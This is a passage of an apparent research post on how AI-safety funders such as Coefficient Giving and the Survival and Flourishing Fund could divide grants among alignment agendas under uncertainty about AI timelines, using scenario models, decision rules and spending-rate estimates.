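Choosing the prior is the hard part, as another commenter objected. A drug company can look up how often promising compounds failed in later trials, but nobody has a list of past alignment agendas and how much risk each one averted. Without such a list, a funder can still check the highest estimate more carefully than the others, since it is the most likely to contain an error in its favour.

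### Choosing without probabilities

Some analysts prefer to avoid probabilities that nobody can defend. They can instead use exploratory modelling, a family of methods from long-range planning in which a computer combines different assumptions to generate thousands of possible futures. The analyst tests each candidate plan in all of them and looks for the groups of futures in which it fails. The analyst then changes the plan or adds signposts, which are events that trigger a change prepared in advance. For a funder, the start of US-China talks on a pause could be a signpost for moving money into theoretical research.

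The method suits fields where surprises are common, and people have recently proposed it for AI governance. It works only if the signpost appears early enough to act on. Governments may keep negotiations secret until a deal is nearly done, in which case funding for theory would arrive late.

The best single agenda in the invented example also depends on which rule a funder uses to choose under uncertainty, and three reasonable rules give three different answers from the same nine payoffs. Safeguards have the highest expected value. Interpretability has the best worst case, because its payoff never falls below 0.4. Theory has the smallest maximum regret (the largest gap between an agenda's payoff and the best available in the same scenario), because safeguards and interpretability both fall at least 2.0 short in a pause.

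Mixtures limit losses better than any of these single choices. With constant returns, a budget of 69% safeguards, 18% interpretability and 13% theory has a payoff of about 0.77 in all three scenarios, so its expected value is also about 0.77. That is 9% below the expected value of spending everything on safeguards, a reduction many funders would accept because the mixture does two and a half times as much good in a pause lasting years.

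Dickens makes a related argument that safety plans too often depend on long chains of conditions. He counted eight in a shortened account of Google's April 2025 safety plan. If each independently had a 90% chance of holding, there would be only a 43% chance that all eight held. He would prefer several lines of work that fail for different reasons. Three lines that each have a 60% chance of succeeding give a 94% chance that at least one does, if their failures are independent, which is hard to achieve. If all three need the same company to delay a profitable product, they will tend to fail together, and the chance could be as low as 60%. Dividing money among evaluations, interpretability and theory protects more against a wrong guess about the timeline than against companies ignoring all three.

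A third approach is to list the best strategy for each set of conditions. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) does this for three government strategies across a range of AI timelines and levels of alignment difficulty. Cooperative development of AI does best when alignment is easier and timelines are longer. Racing for a strategic advantage becomes more attractive on shorter timelines or at moderate difficulty. A global moratorium may be necessary if alignment is very hard or timelines are extremely short. The comparison assumes all three are possible, though the paper rates a moratorium as the hardest to bring about.

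Such a table is easy to read and requires no forecast, but it doesn't show how much better the best strategy is. In the invented example, interpretability beats safeguards by 0.2 in a slowdown of months and theory beats safeguards by 2.7 in a pause, but a table of winners would show both in the same way. One commenter raised this problem about the governance table, arguing that even a modest chance that alignment is hard should favour a moratorium, since misalignment would be so much worse than an unnecessary delay. An author agreed that each entry shows the best option when the conditions are known for certain, and that a full set of probabilities would probably favour a moratorium more heavily. He added that a half-successful moratorium could be the worst outcome, because the countries that kept to it would lose the chance to develop defences.

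Defenders of expected value reply that all these methods still weight the scenarios, only without stating the weights. If the chance of no slowdown is 38%, of a slowdown of months 41% and of a pause 21%, all three agendas have the same expected value, so there is no expected-value reason to prefer safeguards to the mixed budget. Choosing the mixed budget for its worst case therefore amounts to acting on those probabilities. In exploratory modelling, the weights come from the choice of which futures to generate. If half of them contain a long pause, requiring a plan to succeed in 90% of them treats the pause as a serious possibility, while leaving pauses out treats them as impossible.

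The reply is correct, but the methods are still useful. A funder can check whether the probabilities implied by the mixture are believable. The implied 21% chance of a pause is only slightly above AI 2040's range of 5–20%. The implied 41% chance of a slowdown lasting months is harder to accept for anyone who expects companies to race. A funder who rejects it can give less to interpretability and theory, knowing that this makes the worst case worse.

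## Whether funders have used these models

Any division of money among research agendas implies weights on the scenarios, even if the funder never writes them down. Funders could make those weights explicit to very different degrees:

- A scenario-weighted model sets the budget, and grants follow its totals.
- Staff estimate probabilities or leverage, but grantmakers don't have to follow the estimates.
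- Timelines affect decisions, but the funder explains how only in words.
- Nothing published connects the funder's choices to timelines.

The Future of Life Institute funded the Global Priorities Project's 2015 proposal for such a model, but the abstract contains no commitment by the institute to use the results in its own grantmaking.

Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both use quantitative methods, but neither appears to have published a budget derived from AI scenarios. Their practice is weak evidence about other funders of alignment research, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, Schmidt Sciences and Longview Philanthropy, which may make decisions quite differently.

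### The numbers Coefficient Giving has collected

Coefficient Giving has tried for years to quantify the value of its spending. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher there, described in a public question-and-answer session (*AMA*, 2021) trying to estimate how much the "last long-termist dollar" would reduce existential risk. The last dollar is the least valuable one a funder expects to spend before the money runs out. A funder should make a grant now if it does more good per dollar than that, and otherwise save the money. The estimate depends on timelines, because the arrival of advanced AI limits how long the funder has to find something better.

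In another *AMA* in October 2023, Jason Schukraft wrote that the team he led, which compared global catastrophic risks, was producing a batch of back-of-the-envelope calculations for different focus areas and comparing AI grants with biosecurity grants. He warned that the results of such calculations depend heavily on their assumptions, and that the organisation had no official position on AI timelines or the chance of catastrophe. He said the team might survey senior leaders from time to time to see how their answers varied.

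Coefficient Giving ran an internal survey in 2024. Levin, who works there, took his leverage multipliers of 3 and one-third in *Timelines to what?* from its median answers. This may be the kind of survey Schukraft had in mind, though nothing published confirms it. Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have released the questions, the answers or the number of respondents.

In the survey, people at a major funder gave numerical estimates of something close to leverage, but the survey doesn't show that any grant depended on their answers. Levin's post is one employee's proposal for how people should think about timelines, and he calls his use of the survey crude. A median also doesn't show how much respondents disagreed, and Cotton-Barratt's colleagues disagreed widely when he asked them similar questions.

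The answers may also be out of date. Coefficient Giving expects to spend about six times as much on AI safety in 2026 as it did in 2024, and in the logarithmic model new money reduces the advantage of short timelines. Suppose the field would have done three times as much work by 2036 as by 2028, so that work aimed at 2028 was worth three times as much as work aimed at 2036. If donors then fund extra work equal to the 2028 total, both totals rise by that amount, and the ratio falls from 3 to 2.

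Coefficient Giving closed Schukraft's former team in mid-2025. The person who led it in its last year explained that the program teams had more expertise and better contacts in their own fields, so a separate team had little to add on priorities. The team had ended up supporting various projects and trying to improve how the organisation evaluates grants. A separate team works better in global health, where staff can learn a new literature and build a quantitative model from it.

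Some of the people best placed to build a scenario model have also left Coefficient Giving. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) lists Cotra, Joe Carlsmith and Tom Davidson among those who left in 2025. Davidson and MacAskill together argued for saving money until the intelligence explosion. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, welcomes the growth of outside research groups but sees a large gap between a good theoretical paper, for example on using AI labour for safety, and a funding plan. He says rebuilding an internal AI research team may be a priority for 2026.

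### Timelines in its grants and teams

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) shows its choices among technical agendas most clearly. The organisation offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 research areas. Staff marked eight areas as favourites, including practical uses of interpretability and control evaluations, which test whether safeguards hold up when an AI system tries to get round them. They set a higher bar for three others: more transparent model designs, conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence.

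Two concerns shaped the list. The first is that AI agents near human level might automate most knowledge work within a few years. The second is that AI might then go far beyond human ability, and safety techniques that depend on AI being unable to outwit people would stop working. The formula requires mutually exclusive scenarios, but both of these can happen in the same future, one after the other. Coefficient Giving didn't assign a probability to either or discuss a slowdown.

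The staff acknowledged that the list leaned towards areas their evaluators already knew and was not meant to rank areas by importance. The higher bar for new approaches to superintelligence could therefore reflect a low expected payoff, a belief that the work will take too long, or the difficulty of judging unfamiliar proposals. A long pause would weaken the objection about time, but it wouldn't help reviewers tell good theories from bad ones. If the staff wrote down the payoffs they expected in each scenario, readers could see which reason applied.

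The call also favoured short projects, expecting each to last between six months and two years. But it also offered start-up money for academic laboratories and new institutes, which could support slower work. The response to the call helped raise the organisation's technical AI safety giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants.

Claire Zabel's team at Coefficient Giving finds and carries out projects that she thinks will be especially useful if transformative AI arrives soon, according to the staff profile *Claire Zabel*. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes the other AI teams as organised by theme and hedging across different possible timelines. This is a kind of division by scenario, but Coefficient Giving hasn't published the share of the budget that goes to Zabel's team or any rule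 for setting that share.

Shorter timelines have also changed what the grantmakers do. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post, a staff member writes that one team closed a call for proposals to spend more time finding founders for organisations that nobody had applied to start. The missing projects listed in the post include technology for verifying agreements. That technology would matter most if governments agreed to limit AI development, so this is the closest these documents come to a slowdown scenario. On the four-part scale, Coefficient Giving has collected numbers that nobody is required to follow, and it explains its actual decisions about timelines in words.

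### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's marginal values

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and sometimes for other donors. It calculates the amounts using the S-Process, or "simulation process". Each recommender in a small group (six people in the second round of 2023) gives every applicant a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. An algorithm then takes the recommenders in turn and distributes money on behalf of each, according to that person's curves (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

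The published amounts for 2025 also came from Tallinn's and the recommenders' numerical estimates of each grant's marginal utility, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The fund expects to distribute $20–40 million for 2026, with Tallinn providing guidance on his priorities. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* allots $10–20 million of this to a main track with six recommenders, while smaller tracks focus on freedom and fairness.

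This is the marginal value in the general formula, including diminishing returns, and it determines actual grants. But the scenarios that the S-Process simulates are different ways of delegating money to recommenders, not different futures for AI. No published use of timeline or slowdown scenarios in the process has been found. Recommenders may well consider timelines when drawing their curves, and Tallinn's guidance may also influence them, but each curve combines all of a recommender's beliefs into a single number per dollar.

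For example, suppose a project to test AI systems for deception is worth 10 points per dollar if AI arrives soon and 2 if it arrives late. A recommender who gives early AI a 28% chance values the project at 0.28 × 10 + 0.72 × 2, or about 4.2. A second recommender, who gives it a 60% chance, gets 6.8. A third, who also gives early AI a 28% chance but rates the project's staff 1.6 times as highly as the first does, also gets about 6.8. If new evidence then makes early AI less likely, the second recommender should cut the estimate much more than the third, but nobody could tell this from the two curves.

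Taking turns does have one advantage over averaging everyone's beliefs. It protects against a wrong consensus about timelines, and nobody has to state a timeline. Suppose six recommenders with equal budgets choose among safeguards, interpretability and theory, with constant returns and the payoffs from the invented example. Five of them put the chance of a long pause at 10% and one puts it at 40%. The average is 15%, which is below the 23% at which theory overtakes safeguards, so a single funder with the average belief would give theory nothing. With turn-taking, the sixth recommender gives their whole share, about 17% of the money, to theory.

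The inputs are still matters of judgement. In a comment on the recruitment post, someone who has served as a recommender said that temporary grantmakers investigate for a month or two and then move millions of dollars using "common-sense models", such as that an organisation seems good and underfunded. Recommenders using a scenario table would still rely on such impressions, but the table would separate their view of the organisation from their view of the future.

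### How present effort divides by timeline

Nobody seems to have measured how much alignment money or labour goes to work aimed at early AI versus later AI, though Delaney has suggested doing so. Levin isn't sure that the field's actual division is far from his own weights, but he gives no count.

Ord thinks the people who already work on making the AI transition go well are "hedging strongly against early transformative AI". A commenter on *Broad Timelines* disagreed, arguing that the field does too much research on solving alignment and too little work on lengthening timelines, although alignment is less likely to be solved in time if AI comes early. The commenter also said that people who study other problems rarely ask how those problems would get solved on a short timeline. The two may be addressing different questions, since Ord describes what people are preparing for and the commenter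 doubts that those preparations would work if AI came early. A survey that only asked researchers which dates they had in mind would not measure whether their preparations would work.

Classifying grants would be hard even with full access to a funder's records. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, to scale up what it describes as rigorous alignment research. That is about 16% of the $1 billion the funder expects to commit to AI safety this year. Labelling the whole grant "short-timeline" rather than "long-timeline" would therefore shift the split by about 16 percentage points, which is more than the 13% that Levin gives to all the years after 2036. A grant's length doesn't settle its label either. Coefficient Giving also recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over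 three years for Epoch AI, and either group could produce results that people use long after the money is spent.

A funder could avoid the labels by asking grantmakers what share of a project's expected value comes from each timeline scenario. A grantmaker might estimate 50% from scenarios in which AI arrives before 2029, 30% from 2029–2036 and 20% from later. The funder could then add up these shares, weighted by grant size. Coefficient Giving's staff already record forecasts of the main outcomes they expect from grants, so this would mean asking them for one more estimate. The estimates would also include the value that short-timeline work keeps if AI arrives late, which a count of labels leaves out.

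### Spending against the 2022 recommendation

More is known about total spending. In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was spending at most 3% of its capital a year on AI risk, and they recommended at least 5%, based on their model. Coefficient Giving has since steeply increased its funding for AI safety, security and building up the field.

| Year | Committed | Share of a $20 billion pot |
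|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $351 million | 1.8% |
| 2026 | more than $1 billion expected | at least 5% |

The right-hand column is rough. One outside observer estimated the total that the organisation could ever spend at more than $20 billion, but that money also has to pay for global health, farm animal welfare and everything else. The 2022 model counted only the money set aside for AI. If half of the $20 billion is for AI, the 2026 rate is 10%. If the share is one-eighth, as the model assumed for the wider community in 2022, the rate is 40%, which is higher than any the model recommended.

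Cook's later simulation, which allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, recommended spending about 8% of the AI pot a year until 2030. At that rate, the present $1 billion a year implies a pot of $12.5 billion. The main model recommended 30% for a problem of medium difficulty with a median date of 2030, which implies a pot of $3.3 billion. The 2026 budget therefore fits the more cautious simulation if Coefficient Giving intends to devote more than half of a $20 billion fortune to AI, but nobody has said publicly whether it does.

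The model treats the whole community as a single fund, so other donors' money counts too. The recruitment post mentions dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. If they hold another $20 billion and have spent little of it so far, the combined spending rate this year is about 2.5%, roughly what Cook and Corlouer thought it was in 2022.

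The organisation's reasoning for concluding that it was spending too slowly differed from the model's. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) judged that its spending on technical AI safety in 2024 had been too slow. He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior people and disappointing returns from earlier grants, and admitted that the organisation had been slow to notice how progress in AI was raising the value of technical research. He left open whether to advise Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz and the organisation's largest funder, to spend significantly faster. The founders aim to give their money away within their lifetimes, which sets a schedule of decades regardless of when AI arrives.

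By 2026 Coefficient Giving had decided to move faster, partly because, it says, timelines have shortened. It also expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be ready for their money. Organisations need calendar time to hire and expand, so it thinks a dollar they receive today is worth more than one they receive in two years. Carol N's case against saving also rests on the money that other donors will bring later, but Carol N expects that money to make later donations less valuable. Coefficient Giving hopes that grants made now will make the later money more valuable. Cook and Corlouer's model can't represent this effect of early grants because it has no organisations that grow at their own speed.

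### Why grantmakers rely on judgement

Coefficient Giving is limited more by staff time than by money. By the recruitment post's estimate, a new AI grantmaker would move more than $30 million in a first year, and perhaps more than $100 million, and when the organisation hires one fewer, the money usually sits in an account for another year. A month that one such person spends building a model therefore delays roughly $2.5–8 million of grants.

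Scarce staff time also changes what the formula should measure, from good done per dollar to good done per week of the grantmaker's time. Suppose a grantmaker can place $2 million a week with existing safeguards teams but only $1 million a week in theory, where somebody first has to find a founder. In the invented example, safeguards do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar as theory, so they do three times as much per week of the grantmaker's time. Creating a new organisation takes far more labour per dollar at first, but in Coefficient Giving's experience it can bring better results later. The funder's teams are free to weigh this trade-off differently.

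Berger has a further reason for moving away from marginal calculation. His organisation has traditionally tried to equalise marginal returns, so that a dollar does about as much good in any of its funds. He now thinks that many of its best grants were far better than the marginal one, and were possible only because staff recruited a founder and in effect built the grantee. A table of payoffs ranks agendas that are ready for funding, so it can't easily rank projects that don't exist yet.

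Some good grants were also hard to spot in advance. In 2019 the organisation gave $250,000 to a summer programme for AI safety researchers that some Stanford students ran as a side project. It grew into MATS, which now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. No one filling in a table in 2019 would have predicted those figures. The example is chosen with hindsight, though, and judging the organisation's instincts would also require a list of the side projects that failed.

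The organisation also has no single set of beliefs to put into a model. Berger describes its approach to AI as diversified, with no single theory of how to make AI go well and a preference for work that seems good across many futures. Donors other than Good Ventures, who have their own priorities, provided about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024, so he considers it increasingly wrong to picture one funder making decisions from the top. The organisation has since delegated more decisions, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Different grants may therefore be based on different timelines.

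### What a rough model could still add

Most of these are reasons not to let a model set the budget, and they have less force against using one as a check. Berger's account of his mistakes is the best evidence for using one as a check. He writes that he began each of the last few years expecting "on some level" that AI progress would slow down, and that it kept not happening. An expectation that vague can't be scored. If he had written down a 60% chance of a slowdown each January, three misses in a row would have been hard to overlook, because someone whose 60% forecasts were accurate would miss three in a row only about 6% of the time.

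The delay in funding technical research is a similar case. Experiments on AI systems became more valuable as the systems became capable enough to show the behaviour that researchers worried about. A funder that had written down an estimate of the research's payoff, and which capabilities it depended on, would have had a reason to revise the estimate whenever a new model came out. Funding might then have increased sooner, although hiring was the other obstacle, and a better estimate wouldn't have helped the funder hire a senior grantmaker.

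In the invented example with logarithmic returns, an equal split does nearly as much good as the best one, so a funder who is already roughly balanced gains little from a model. But a funder who gave 80% to safeguards, 15% to interpretability and 5% to theory would do as much good as the best split of a budget a third smaller. On a billion dollars a year, that is equivalent to losing more than $300 million, which is enough to justify some effort on a model. The main use of a rough model is to find out which of these situations the funder is in.

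A small version of the model would need only three scenario probabilities and nine payoffs, and ten staff could each write down their estimates in an hour. If a grantmaker's working year of 2,000 hours moves $30–100 million, those ten hours would delay $150,000 to $500,000 of grants. The spread of the estimates would matter as much as the averages. If estimates of leverage differed by a factor of 20, as they did among Cotton-Barratt's colleagues, a recommendation that reversed within that range should not count against a grantmaker's knowledge of the people involved. The exercise would be more useful if everyone gave theory high payoffs in the pause scenario, because that would help Coefficient Giving judge whether the chance of a pause justifies spending more on theoretical work. It already funds some. Its 2025 call included research on why models generalise well or badly, and it recently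 approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages other mathematicians to work on AI safety.
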